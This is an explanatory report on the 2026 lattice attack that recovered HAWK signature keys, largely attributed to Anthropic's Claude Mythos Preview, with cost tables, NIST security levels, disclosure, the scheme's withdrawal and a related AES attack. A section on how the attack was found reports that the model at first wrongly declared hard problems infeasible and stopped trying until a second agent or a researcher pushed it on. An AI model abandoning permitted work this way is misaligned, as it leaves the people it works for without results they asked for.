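The main theorem applies to all HAWK keys whose number of coefficients, n, is a power of two and at least 4. It shows that an attacker can recover an equivalent key by solving a limited number of shortest vector problems, each in dimension n/2 + 1 or lower. Unlike the Guessing Game argument of June 2026, the proof does not rely on unproven assumptions about numbers or lattices.

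The abstract calls this a "polynomial-time reduction", meaning that the number of shortest vector problems, and the work apart from solving them, grow moderately with the size of the key. Solving each of those problems still takes exponential time, so the attack as a whole takes exponential time too.

The theorem also doesn't establish how long it takes to solve one such problem. If Straznickas and Weis used only a method with a proven running time, the attack on HAWK-512 would take roughly 2^257 operations, far more than the old attack was thought to need. Practical estimates assume a faster technique called sieving, which gathers an enormous number of lattice vectors and combines them into shorter ones. Estimates of its speed are based on heuristics and experiments. HAWK's designers estimated the running time of the old attack in the same way, so the assumption doesn't favor either attack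 in the comparison.

### The cost of one block

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of solving one block of size β at 2^(0.292β) operations. For HAWK-256 the designers had estimated a blocksize of 211, and 0.292 × 211 is 61.6, or about 62 bits. The new attack needs at most 129, and 0.292 × 129 is 37.7, or about 38 bits. The same calculation for all three sizes gives:

| | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
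|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksize, old attack | 211 | 452 | 940 |
| Blocksize, new attack | 129 | 257 | 513 |
| Cost of one block, old attack | 2^62 | 2^132 | 2^274 |
| Cost of one block, new attack | 2^38 | 2^75 | 2^150 |

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the work needed to attack HAWK-256 had fallen from 2^64 to 2^38, whereas the paper starts from 2^62. Anthropic does not explain the difference there. The higher figure may be HAWK-256's nominal security of 64 bits. It also matches a second estimate by Bos and colleagues, whose simpler model gave a blocksize of 220 and therefore an exponent of 0.292 × 220, or about 64.2. The two starting points differ by a factor of four, which is small beside a speed-up of at least 2^24, or about 17 million.

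### The cost of the whole attack

The rule of thumb leaves out a lot, including the number of blocks an attacker has to solve. The designers, like Straznickas and Weis, calculated their totals with a more detailed model that counts logic gates, the elementary operations inside a processor. The model also accounts for a known shortcut that lets a sieve solve a block while working in somewhat fewer dimensions.

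In this model, solving one block for HAWK-512 takes 2^141 gates with the old attack and 2^86 with the new one. The designers assumed the attacker would have to solve at least 512 (2^9) blocks, which brought their total to 2^150 gates. The new proof allows for up to about 2^22 blocks, so the total is now at most 2^108. For HAWK-1024, the total falls from 2^288 to at most 2^182.

This comparison probably understates the improvement. The designers cautiously used the smallest plausible number of blocks, while the new totals use the largest number the proof allows. Lattice reduction also tends to succeed with smaller blocks than anyone can prove sufficient. When Straznickas and Weis applied the designers' style of estimate to the new lattice, they got blocksizes of 205 for HAWK-512 and 432 for HAWK-1024, and totals of about 2^81 and 2^147.

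These lower figures are less certain. The designers had checked their model in experiments on HAWK's original lattice, but Straznickas and Weis did not run the equivalent simulation for the new lattice. They estimate that this makes the blocksize uncertain by about 10, or 2.4 bits. Both the old and new totals omit memory access and some known overheads of sieving.

### Why "halved" is approximate

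Anthropic summarized the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. How accurate that is depends on the measure. For HAWK-512, the blocksize falls 43 percent, from 452 to 257, but the exponent in the total gate count falls only 28 percent, from 150 to 108.

The main reason is that these pairs mix two kinds of figure. The old blocksize of 452 is a prediction of what would work in practice, while 257 is a size that provably suffices. The provable size for the old attack was 513, so the new one is almost exactly half. Predictions from a single model fall from 457 to 205, a drop of slightly more than half. The exponents of the heuristic totals also fall by nearly half, 46 percent for HAWK-512 and 49 percent for HAWK-1024. According to The Hacker News, HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the necessary blocksize.

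In terms of work, going from 2^150 to 2^81 gates makes the attack about 10^21 times cheaper.

The attack also makes recovering the key the easiest way to break HAWK-512. Bos and colleagues had estimated that recovering the key and forging a single signature both required a blocksize of 452. Now even an attacker who wants to forge only one signature would do better to recover the key.

### Measured against NIST's security levels

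NIST does not define its security levels in bits. A scheme meets a level if breaking it takes at least as many resources as a particular attack on an existing standard. For levels I, III and V, that attack is a search for the key of AES, the most widely used cipher, with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* gives estimates of how many gates these searches take on an ordinary computer:

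| NIST level | Attack used as the benchmark | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| I | AES-128 key search | 2^143 |
| III | AES-192 key search | 2^207 |
| V | AES-256 key search | 2^272 |

HAWK-512 was meant for level I, and its old total of 2^150 was 7 bits above the threshold. The new total of 2^108 is 35 bits below it, and the heuristic figure is 62 bits below. Level I is NIST's lowest level, so HAWK-512 no longer qualifies for any.

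HAWK-1024, the largest version of HAWK, was meant for level V and had a margin of 16 bits. At 2^182, it falls short of both level V and level III but still comfortably meets level I. At the heuristic 2^147, it exceeds level I by only about 4 bits and would offer slightly less security than the designers had claimed for HAWK-512.

NIST requires a scheme to reach the threshold on every measure it considers relevant to practical security, not only gate count, and it acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain. A change to the cost model could matter for HAWK-1024, whose heuristic total is so close to the threshold. To matter for HAWK-512, the change would have to increase the attack's estimated work by a factor of at least 2^35, or about 34 billion.

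### Two recovered keys

Straznickas and Weis also carried out the attack on HAWK-256, the challenge size. They generated two public keys with the official HAWK software and recovered a working secret key for each, with no failed attempts. Each recovery took a few hours on a single server with 96 processor cores, and most of that time was spent on sieving. The Hacker News reported that the released program is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes.

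The program replaces the steps of the proven procedure with faster heuristic ones and takes two shortcuts near the end. This matters little for the demonstration, because a recovered key is easy to test. The program signs a message with the key, and HAWK's reference software checks the signature against the original public key.

As in the toy example, a recovered key may differ from the original. Two runs against one of the public keys produced two different secret keys, both of which passed the test. The program outputs 592 bytes of equivalent signing material and does not recover the 96-byte seed from which HAWK-256 generates its secret key.

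Tests on smaller keys, which Straznickas and Weis generated with their own code, show how quickly the work grows:

| Coefficients (n) | Time to recover a key | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.7 seconds | 1 |
| 32 | 1.4 seconds | 1 |
| 64 | 19 seconds | 1 |
| 128 | 8.6 minutes | 1 |
| 256 | about 3.7 hours | 96 |

Doubling the number of coefficients from 64 to 128 multiplied the attack's running time by 27. If all 96 cores were busy throughout, going from 128 to 256 multiplied the total computing time by about 2,500. In a polynomial-time attack, the factor for each doubling would approach a constant as the keys got larger.

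The timings also show that a figure like 2^38 is a poor guide to how long an attack will take. A single core performing three billion steps per second would finish 2^38 steps in a minute and a half. The rule of thumb is more useful for comparing two attacks. The old attack on HAWK-256 would have taken the same server about 7,000 years by that rule and about 1,800 years by the gate model.

### What remains impractical

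Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512, and their released program accepts only HAWK-256 keys. A rough extrapolation from the HAWK-256 run, using the blocksizes from the theorem, puts an attack on HAWK-512 at about 75 million years on the same server by the rule of thumb and about 7 million by the gate model, even if the server had enough memory. Anthropic says attacking the larger keys is still impractical.

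No deployed system is at risk. The attack depends on HAWK publishing the Gram matrix of its secret basis. Straznickas and Weis state that the attack does not apply to Falcon, whose public keys take a different form.

HAWK-1024 remains far out of reach even on the heuristic estimate, but HAWK-512 may not be. *Update on category 1 security*, a pqc-forum message about NIST's lowest security level, roughly estimates that an attack of 2^143 gates is 6 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond what a nation state might manage. That would put a state's limit between 2^110 and 2^123 gates, and both new totals for HAWK-512 are below it.

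The comparison with AES makes HAWK-512 look weaker than it is, because searching for an AES key takes very little memory and sieving takes a great deal. Bos and colleagues estimate that the old attack on HAWK-512 needs more than 2^100 bits of memory. The new attack needs much less because it uses smaller blocks, but memory would still be a serious obstacle. HAWK-512 is impractical to break with today's machines, but it no longer has the safety margin expected of a signature standard that must last for decades.

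## How was the attack found, checked and made public?

The Anthropic researcher who ran the HAWK project came from theoretical computer science and did not specialize in lattices. Anthropic describes the researcher's role as mostly project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of ideas or which software libraries to use for checking calculations. Claude Mythos Preview did most of the mathematics. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours within one week and cost about $100,000 in model usage fees.

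### Several agents and a discarded idea

Anthropic ran several copies of the model as agents that could run programs and message one another. They worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with the programming language Python, the mathematics package Sage and a collection of published cryptography papers. The agents reviewed the literature at length, then worked through mathematical arguments and tested them in computer experiments.

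Two agents began to investigate the key idea behind the attack. One soon rejected it as infeasible, but the other continued and found a way to exploit it fully. They kept exchanging messages until both agreed that the attack worked. The model then wrote a program that carried out the whole attack and tested the result, so the operator did not have to rely on the mathematical argument alone.

Anthropic published a second result on the same day, an improved attack on a weakened version of the cipher AES. As in the HAWK project, the model at first gave up too early on a problem with a reputation for difficulty. It concluded in the first runs that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A second agent had corrected this mistake in the HAWK project. This time a researcher did, replying that models tend to consider such problems impossible and so do not try.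 The model then reorganized its setup to search for new ideas. Over the three days of work on the final target, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, which urged the model to pursue hard, original results and contained no cryptography.

This account of the discovery comes from Anthropic alone. For HAWK, the company published the paper, the code and a short summary of how the work had gone, whereas for AES it published the researcher's prompts and a record of the model's reasoning when it found the central idea. Saarinen, who used two other AI models to test the Guessing Game attack, complains that AI companies make research sound like the product of single prompts. In his experience, models cannot reliably produce anything very advanced in one attempt, and a person has to direct the work. Anthropic does not claim that one prompt was enough for HAWK, but it describes its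 operator as having a much smaller role than Saarinen had in his own project.

### Who deserves the credit?

In its announcement, Anthropic says Mythos Preview worked "mostly autonomously". Stephen Weis, one of the paper's two authors, announced the attack on the pqc-forum and credited it to the model "with minimal technical guidance from people", a phrase quoted by the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). Straznickas and Weis are more restrained in the paper, where they call most of the mathematical discoveries "AI-assisted" and say they mainly directed, organized and verified the AI's work.

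They also thank Thomas Pornin and the rest of the HAWK team for feedback on how to credit some components of the attack, "something AI-assisted work makes more difficult". One likely reason is that a model's output can include an idea from the literature without its source, and an operator from outside the field may not recognize where it came from.

The next day, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" but extends well-known tools. In his view, someone had applied those tools much more thoroughly than anyone before. He found this particularly concerning because AI excels at that kind of work. He still considered the result very meaningful, since HAWK had stood a real chance of becoming a standard.

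Van Gent's judgment that only one modest step had been missing supports the same conclusion. Ducas told Leiden University that a final step is often easier "because you know where you want to go", and that finding the right direction is harder. The published record supports him, since Van Gent and Pulles had explained in 2025 what an attacker should look for and how much it would help, and NIST had asked in May 2026 for more analysis of the problem that the attack concerns. Mythos Preview had access to published work and did not have to find the direction itself.

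However, the missing step probably looks smaller in hindsight than it did at the time. Van Gent and Pulles had offered their theorem as evidence that new automorphisms were hard to find, and nobody published one in the following fourteen months. Specialists had also focused on complex conjugation since long before HAWK existed. When Gentry and Szydlo suggested an extension of their algorithm in 2002, they limited it to cases where the relevant symmetry was conjugation. Saarinen calls both conjugation and the sign change that Mythos Preview used, replacing X with −X, "well-known". The model connected this familiar symmetry to a published target, which no specialist had done in print.

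### Two weaker attacks in the same month

An anonymous preprint dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, described a different attack on HAWK. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Hengyi Luo identified himself on the pqc-forum as the author and wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with minimal human guidance. The attack reduces key recovery to shortest vector problems in dimension 3n/4 + 1, or 385 for HAWK-512. The attacker only needs to find vectors within a certain factor of the shortest length.

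Luo had worked with Jiang and colleagues on the 2024 paper that broke HAWK's original forgery assumption. Luo's project was a different kind of test from Anthropic's, because a specialist like Luo can choose a promising problem and recognize a good answer even while giving the model little guidance. Anthropic had already sent its attack to HAWK's designers in June, so the preprint's date does not make Luo's attack the earlier one. At the time of the forum discussion, the designers were still checking Luo's preprint and a follow-up that extended its geometric idea to larger modules.

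Leiden University also reports that later that week "a human" reached results similar to the AI model's, but does not name the person. The description best fits the preprint by Mureau and Pellet-Mary, although it has two authors. They submitted it to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post new papers, on 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement. They had probably begun the work before the announcement, since two days is a short time to develop and write up such a result.

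Mureau and Pellet-Mary used the reduction to a quaternion problem that they had published with Chevignard and colleagues to replace HAWK-512's lattice of 1,024 dimensions with one of 768. They then adapted Ducas's block method to the new lattice and obtained a bound of 385, the same as in Luo's preprint. Straznickas and Weis had also obtained a lattice of 768 dimensions when they tried their construction with complex conjugation, which suggests that the choice of symmetry explains much of the difference between 385 and Anthropic's 257.

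| Work | Date | Largest dimension required | For HAWK-512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducas's earlier method | 2023 | n + 1 | 513 |
| Luo's preprint, attributed to GPT-5.6 | 17 July 2026 | 3n/4 + 1 | 385 |
| Straznickas and Weis | 28 July 2026 | n/2 + 1 | 257 |
| Mureau and Pellet-Mary | 30 July 2026 | 3n/4 + 1 | 385 |

Even a bound of 385 would have been a serious problem for HAWK-512, whose designers had assumed a blocksize of 452. By the usual rule of thumb, that reduction cuts the work of solving each block by a factor of about 2^20, and HAWK-512 had cleared NIST's lowest security level by only 7 bits. Unless the new methods needed far more blocks, HAWK-512 would have fallen below that level even without Anthropic's attack. Several researchers could therefore have weakened HAWK in the summer of 2026, but only the Anthropic paper halved the dimension.

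Cong Ling, a co-author of the Guessing Game paper, saw the episode as a defeat for human researchers. In the forum message that Saarinen reproduces, Ling called it "a historic moment in cryptology" and wrote that AI had outpaced the group twice. Anthropic's model produced the stronger result on reducing the dimension, and colleagues used AI to show that one of the Guessing Game's assumptions was wrong. Ling's claim to have been close on reducing the dimension rests on a method that might reduce HAWK-512 to a problem in 512 dimensions. That is only one fewer than the 513 that Ducas had already proved sufficient, although the problem has extra structure that an attacker might be able to use.

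### From private disclosure to publication

Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, between four and eight weeks before publishing it. The company also asked academics to confirm its findings, gave advance copies to partners in the US government and industry, and discussed the implications with them. It did not name these partners or say when the discussions took place.

HAWK's designers already had the attack when Saarinen published his analysis of the Guessing Game on 5 July. The main benefit of delaying publication was that the people who knew the scheme best could first check the attack for mistakes. Researchers who find a flaw in deployed software often warn its makers first so that they have time to repair it, but HAWK had no users to protect.

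On Tuesday, 28 July, Anthropic released its announcement, the HAWK and AES papers and the accompanying code. Weis posted the HAWK result to the pqc-forum that day and thanked the designers for helping to verify it. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the post did not make clear whether the designers had reviewed the proof, run the program or both. In the paper, Straznickas and Weis thank the designers for "reviewing the work", which is no more specific. They submitted the paper to the Cryptology ePrint Archive on 3 August, and the archive approved it three days later, according to its record there.

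Daniel Apon, who had commented on HAWK's prospects when the third round began, replied on the forum that the result had checked out independently. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* places his reply "within hours" of the announcement, and Qtonic Quantum, which cites the forum thread directly, puts it at about five hours, on the same evening. The Hacker News found no replies in the thread and no independent reproduction of the HAWK-256 key recovery, but it may have looked before Apon replied. None of these accounts explains whether Apon checked the proof, ran the program or used some other method, so his reply is evidence of an outside check but not necessarily of another recovered key.

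Qtonic Quantum dates the withdrawal to about 17 hours after Weis's post. The company notes that this was the time between public disclosure and public withdrawal. The designers had already had weeks to examine the mathematics.

### Why a recovered key is easy to check

Anyone can check a claimed HAWK key without understanding how the attacker found it. In the toy example, the checker computes the Gram matrix of the claimed basis and compares it with the public key Q. The basis (2, 1) and (1, 1) passes, but the basis (2, 1) and (1, 0) fails because the inner product of its two vectors is 2 and the corresponding entry in Q is 3.

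Anthropic released a program that lets anyone generate a new HAWK-256 key and try to recover it, so skeptics do not have to rely on the two public keys that Anthropic chose. Green notes that the attackers can hand over the code and let other people test it.

Recovering a HAWK-256 key does not confirm the new security estimates for the larger versions. Nobody can run those attacks, so the estimates rest on the proof and the cost model. Straznickas and Weis also released a script that runs exact checks of the main statements about their new lattice, using random keys with up to 32 coefficients. For example, the script counts the shortest vectors in the lattice for a 32-coefficient key, which should number exactly 34 according to the theory. Tests on small keys can expose a wrong formula, but they cannot replace a proof for all sizes. The designers were also unusually well placed to review the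 argument, because Ducas and Pulles had helped develop the methods it uses.

The Guessing Game had offered no such quick test, and Saarinen had to build much of the algorithm to find its mistake.

### Why the AES result took nearly a month

AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Anthropic's second paper, which *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* credits to Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, improves a 2013 attack on a seven-round version. The improved attack does not break the full cipher.

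Both the old and the new attack use the meet-in-the-middle method. The attacker works forward from the input and backward from the output, stores intermediate results in a large table, and looks for a match. At one stage of the 2013 attack, the attacker had to try 256 possible values. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes extra work to calculate, so the model also found ways to speed up the calculation. Anthropic estimates that the complete attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before, depending on how one measures the running time.

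Nobody can test that estimate by running the attack, because it requires about 2^105 chosen plaintexts (inputs that the attacker selects and someone else encrypts with the secret key) and at least 2^89 operations. Even with all the data, a thousand computers each performing a billion operations per second would need about 20 million years to perform 2^89 operations.

The researchers therefore had to test the attack in parts. The Hacker News reports that their code recovers complete keys from a miniature AES-like cipher with 24-bit keys. For the real seven-round cipher, the code measures the work needed to create individual table entries and test individual candidates, and the researchers project the total from these measurements. Separate programs in C, Python and Rust check the components. Even if each part works as described, the projection could still contain a mistake, for instance in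 how the work is added up or how often a step has to be repeated.

Mythos Preview took about a week to develop the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, and the several hundred hours that Anthropic's researchers spent on the work included time learning the field and preparing the paper. Specialists might have been faster. The HAWK operator was not a specialist either, but could check the attack by running a program that either recovered a key or failed.

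Judging how much the AES attack improves on earlier work takes expertise, even if every calculation in the paper is correct. Cryptographers often rate such attacks by the largest of their time, memory and data requirements. By that measure, the version that Anthropic describes as 200 to 800 times faster is no improvement, because it still needs 2^105 plaintexts. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, the paper acknowledges this and offers another version that balances the requirements differently, lowering the largest from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5. Green called the result real but small progress, and doubted that the gain on paper would produce an equal gain in running time.

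Anthropic's preliminary work on LEA, a cipher for small devices, shows that an attack is much easier to check when a working program can carry it out. After finding the AES attack, Mythos Preview found an attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds. The researchers had not yet worked out how much data the LEA attack needs or why some keys are harder to recover. But they were much more confident that it was correct than they were about the AES attack, because they could choose a random key and have the program recover it within hours.

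## Why did the designers withdraw HAWK instead of repairing it?

HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July 2026 because, they said, making it big enough to restore its security would leave it with little to offer beyond NIST's chosen schemes. According to The Hacker News, they confirmed the attack and said that the straightforward repairs, including doubling the parameters or moving to higher-rank modules, would make HAWK uncompetitive. Qtonic Quantum, citing the same forum thread, reports the same reason. The team had known of the attack since June, so it had considered repairs for longer than the single day between announcement and withdrawal.

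NIST still listed HAWK as a third-round candidate earlier on 29 July and marked it as withdrawn after the team's message. The notice on NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page attributes the withdrawal to the submission team, so NIST never had to decide whether the attack disqualified the scheme.

### Three possible repairs

The designers could have doubled the parameters without a new design by dropping HAWK-512 and offering HAWK-1024, whose polynomials are twice as long, for everyday use. Even under the new attack, HAWK-1024 is about as hard to break as HAWK-512 was meant to be. Anthropic also concluded that HAWK's keys would have to double in size to keep the same security, and that this would remove many of the reasons for choosing the scheme.

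A smaller change, such as drawing the secret polynomials from a different distribution, would not have helped, because the attack by Straznickas and Weis works no matter how the signer chooses the key.

The team's other option was a higher-rank module. The rank is the number of rows in the secret matrix of polynomials. HAWK has rank two, and the published theorem does not cover ranks of three or more.

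The extra rows would make the public key harder to keep small. In the toy example, the public matrix Q has the entries 5, 3, 3 and 2. The signer needs to publish only the 5 and one 3, because the two 3s are always equal and the verifier knows that 5 times the last entry, minus 3², must equal 1. HAWK likewise publishes only two of its matrix's four polynomials. A three-by-three Gram matrix has six distinct entries, and a similar condition would save only one of them. Shorter polynomials could offset part of the growth, but The Hacker News reports only the team's verdict on this option and gives no sizes. The designers were also still checking Luo's follow-up preprint on larger modules, so they could not yet be sure that a higher rank would solve the problem.

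Straznickas and Weis raise the third possibility, which is to use a different number system. Their attack depends on a sign change that replaces X with −X, and some number systems don't have this symmetry.

A small version of HAWK's system, in which X⁸ = −1 and therefore X¹⁶ = 1, shows the difference. Each symmetry of this system replaces X with one of its odd powers. Besides the symmetry that changes nothing, the three that replace X with X⁷, X⁹ or X¹⁵ cancel themselves out when applied twice. For example, applying the X⁹ symmetry twice gives X⁸¹, which equals X because 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16. X¹⁵ is the inverse of X, so that symmetry is complex conjugation. X⁹ equals −X, so that symmetry is the sign change. The X⁷ symmetry combines the two.

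In a system where X⁷ = 1 and X is not 1, the only power with the same property is X⁶, which again gives complex conjugation. Nothing corresponds to the sign change. Straznickas and Weis state that the attack fails in every system where the smallest positive n with Xⁿ = 1 is a power of an odd prime or twice such a power, and they expect many other systems to be vulnerable. Their result does not show that the isomorphism problem is hard in the systems where the attack fails.

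Changing the number system would also have affected how HAWK signs. In HAWK's system, the powers of X are at right angles to one another, so 1 + X has length √2 and the lattice is a square grid. The square grid lets the signer draw each coordinate independently from two small tables. In the system where X³ = 1, the numbers 1 and X are 120 degrees apart, so 1 + X has length 1 and the grid is triangular. A version on a different grid would presumably need a new signing method, new parameters and new security estimates. Bos and colleagues specify HAWK only for systems with 256, 512 or 1,024 coefficients, all of which have the sign change.

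### How HAWK lost its size advantage

*Post-Quantum HAWK Signature Acceleration with RISC-V-Based Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Shrivastava and Banerjee, 2026) described HAWK as more compact than ML-DSA and, because it avoids floating-point arithmetic, simpler to implement than Falcon. Doubling the parameters would have removed the size advantage over ML-DSA, which was part of HAWK's appeal.

The sizes in the table come from the HAWK and Falcon specifications and from FIPS 204, NIST's standard for ML-DSA. ML-DSA-44 is the smallest version of ML-DSA. HAWK-1024 stands in for a doubled HAWK-512. The last column matters when a device must receive both a public key and a signature, as a browser does when it checks a website's certificate.

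| | Public key | Signature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-512 | 897 bytes | 666 bytes | 1,563 bytes |
| HAWK-512 | 1,024 bytes | 555 bytes | 1,579 bytes |
| HAWK-1024 | 2,440 bytes | 1,221 bytes | 3,661 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 3,732 bytes |

HAWK-512's public key and signature together were less than half the size of ML-DSA-44's. Compared with Falcon-512, HAWK-512 had a signature 111 bytes shorter but a longer public key, which made its total 16 bytes larger. HAWK was therefore about as compact as the smallest lattice scheme NIST had chosen, while being faster at signing and easier to program.

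A doubled HAWK's public key and signature would together have been 2.3 times the size of Falcon-512's, and its signature alone would have been almost twice as long. The combined size would have been only 71 bytes, or 2 percent, smaller than that of ML-DSA-44, which NIST rates one security level higher, at level II.

The total more than doubles because the keys and signatures contain more numbers and each number is larger. The HAWK-512 public key holds 768 numbers averaging 10.7 bits each, while the HAWK-1024 public key holds 1,536 averaging 12.7 bits.

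At the highest security level, the team would have needed a new version larger than any in the specification. Even if it were only twice the size of HAWK-1024, its key and signature would have totaled 7,322 bytes, compared with 7,219 for ML-DSA-87, the ML-DSA version for that level, and 3,073 for Falcon-1024.

Qtonic Quantum argues that HAWK was "already marginal" before the attack, citing a participant in the forum thread who observed that HAWK-1024 was about the same size as ML-DSA-44. But before the attack, that comparison favored HAWK, because the designers intended HAWK-1024 for level V, NIST's highest security level, while ML-DSA-44 was intended for level II. After the attack, the comparison counted against HAWK, because users would need HAWK-1024 to be sure of level I.

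This loss was especially serious because NIST required lattice schemes entering the process to significantly outperform Dilithium and Falcon or offer extra security properties. The agency repeated this condition in January 2025 in slides published as the PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). A larger HAWK could hardly claim to meet the performance requirement, and it was poorly placed to qualify through extra security properties because Dao had refuted its BUFF claim.

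### What a larger HAWK could still do well

A doubled HAWK would have kept its integer-only arithmetic, which would still have been an advantage over Falcon on chips without floating-point hardware. But ML-DSA also uses only integers, and it was already a finished standard for anyone who wanted to avoid floating-point calculations and could accept about 3,700 bytes.

It would also have remained fast. The specification gives these figures for a desktop processor, with running times in clock cycles and memory in units of 1,024 bytes:

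| | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing time | 85,400 cycles | 181,000 cycles |
| Verification time | 148,000 cycles | 303,000 cycles |
| Key generation time | 8.4 million cycles | 43.7 million cycles |
| Memory for signing | 4 kilobytes | 7 kilobytes |
| Memory for verification | 6 kilobytes | 11 kilobytes |
| Memory for key generation | 14 kilobytes | 27 kilobytes |

Signing and verification take about twice as long in the larger version, and key generation takes about five times as long. The designers' 2022 tests suggest that a doubled HAWK, signing at half the speed, would still have been roughly twice as fast as Falcon-512 on a desktop processor and seven times as fast without floating-point hardware.

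Memory would have become a problem on the smallest devices. Bos and colleagues mention Infineon's XMC1000 chips, which have 16 kilobytes of working memory, as a possible platform. HAWK-512 can generate keys, sign and verify within that limit, but HAWK-1024 can only sign and verify, so its keys would have to come from another machine. Similar limits apply to the small devices that store cryptocurrency keys, and Blockstream's *Lattice Signatures for Bitcoin* considers whether a signing program fits in their memory.

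Small devices also expose HAWK to attackers who can measure power consumption. A common defense is masking, in which the device splits each secret value into random parts and computes on them separately. Bos and colleagues knew how to mask most of HAWK efficiently, but they listed one step, drawing random points from the tables, as an open research problem. The users most likely to value a larger HAWK for its simple arithmetic would therefore have had to wait for a solution or accept weaker protection.

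A doubled HAWK would have kept one size advantage over ML-DSA-44, a signature half as long. This matters when the verifier already has the public key, as when a device checks software updates with a key its manufacturer built in. On the slow smart-card readers that Bo Lin described, a HAWK-1024 signature would take five messages and about one second, while an ML-DSA-44 signature would take ten messages and two seconds. But a Falcon-512 signature would take only three messages and a little over half a second. A doubled HAWK was therefore best suited to a device that already stores the public key, needs a shorter signature than ML-DSA provides, and cannot run Falcon's signing procedure. That is a much smaller market than the general-purpose one for which the team had designed HAWK-512.

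### The August deadline

The team also had little time for a larger redesign. On 18 May 2026, four days after the third round began, NIST's *Guidelines for tweaks for the Onramp Round 3 Candidates* (2026) set a deadline of 14 August for changes. Each team had to submit a full package, including a specification, working code, test data and a short summary of its changes. HAWK's designers learned of the attack in June, between six and eleven weeks before the deadline, and it became public with 17 days left. The deadline was not completely fixed, since NIST invited teams that expected trouble meeting it to get in touch beforehand.

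The guidelines also limited what a team could change. NIST expected modifications to be "relatively minor", except where its report on the second round had explicitly called for changes. It planned to check whether a change significantly affected the design and required a major reevaluation. It warned that significant changes "may signal that an algorithm is not mature enough for standardization" at that time.

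Moving everyday users from HAWK-512 to HAWK-1024 would probably have counted as a minor change, since the specification, code and test data for the larger version already existed. But the resulting scheme could hardly have met NIST's performance condition. A higher rank or a new number system would have changed the lattice that every part of HAWK depends on, so the team would have needed new security estimates and proofs within weeks, for a scheme whose assumptions NIST already considered relatively novel.

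Neither The Hacker News nor Qtonic Quantum reports that the designers mentioned the deadline when they withdrew, so it is uncertain whether it influenced their decision. The simplest repair would have left HAWK uncompetitive, which was enough reason to reject it. The deadline and the limits on changes mainly help to explain why the team did not stay in the competition while it looked for a better repair.

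By 13 October, NIST's third-round page had a specification and a package of files for each of the other eight candidates, but HAWK's entry had only a link to the team's website and the notice of withdrawal.

### "One step too far"

Ducas took a similar view of the trade-off between security and efficiency, telling Leiden University, "We went one step too far in comparison with the now standardised methods." He said the attack showed that this specific design was less secure than the team had hoped, but not that the underlying mathematics had failed. HAWK could still provide secure signatures, but it would then be too inefficient to be competitive.

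The figures for HAWK-1024 support the claim about secure use. Whether the mathematics failed depends on the problem in question. The attack does not make the general lattice isomorphism problem any easier, but it shows that HAWK's structured version is much easier than the designers had estimated.

Ducas does not say which design choice went too far. Bos and colleagues describe several places where the team gave up theoretical support to make HAWK more efficient. To sign with shorter random vectors, the team departed from the security proof of the earlier scheme by Ducas and van Woerden, so it had to rely on the "one more shortest vector problem". The team also drew secret keys from a simpler distribution than the earlier theory assumed, although its analysis found no practical effect on security. Neither decision explains the attack, which depends on the polynomial structure that kept HAWK's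 public keys small.

The team intends to continue its research. Ducas said that HAWK had succeeded in drawing attention to the lattice isomorphism problem and getting people to test it seriously. He added that the researchers could study the ideas properly now that "the pressure of standardisation is gone". They can now consider other ranks and number systems without preserving HAWK's design or meeting NIST's timetable. But NIST stopped accepting entries for the additional-signatures process in June 2023, so a substantially new scheme would probably have to wait for another call.

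## Does the attack weaken the lattice schemes NIST has already chosen?

The HAWK attack does not work against any of the three lattice schemes that NIST chose in 2022: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA and FN-DSA (Falcon), for signatures. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said so at the time and added that the attack does not extend to lattice cryptography generally. HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine third-round candidates in the additional-signatures process, so its withdrawal left that process with no lattice candidates.

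A similar attack on ML-KEM would have been far more serious than the one on HAWK. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as does OpenSSH, and that Signal and iMessage use it in their messaging protocols. The two signature schemes are less common, although some systems have begun to sign software and certificates with ML-DSA. Key agreement is more urgent than signing because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a large quantum computer exists.

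### What each scheme assumes

Anyone who could quickly find short vectors in lattices of many hundreds of dimensions could break all four schemes. But each scheme relies on a different version of that problem being hard, and a faster method for solving one version doesn't necessarily help with another.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on learning with errors (LWE). *TAPAS* (2025) defines LWE as the problem of recovering a secret vector from many samples, each consisting of a known vector and its inner product with the secret, plus a small error. A toy version uses remainders after division by 17 and the secret (3, 5). The known vector (2, 7) gives 2·3 + 7·5 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7, and (4, 1) gives 17, which leaves 0. School algebra recovers the secret from these two results. But if the keyholder adds errors of 1 and −1 and publishes 8 and 16, the same algebra gives (4, 0) instead of (3,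 5). With hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient way to remove the errors.

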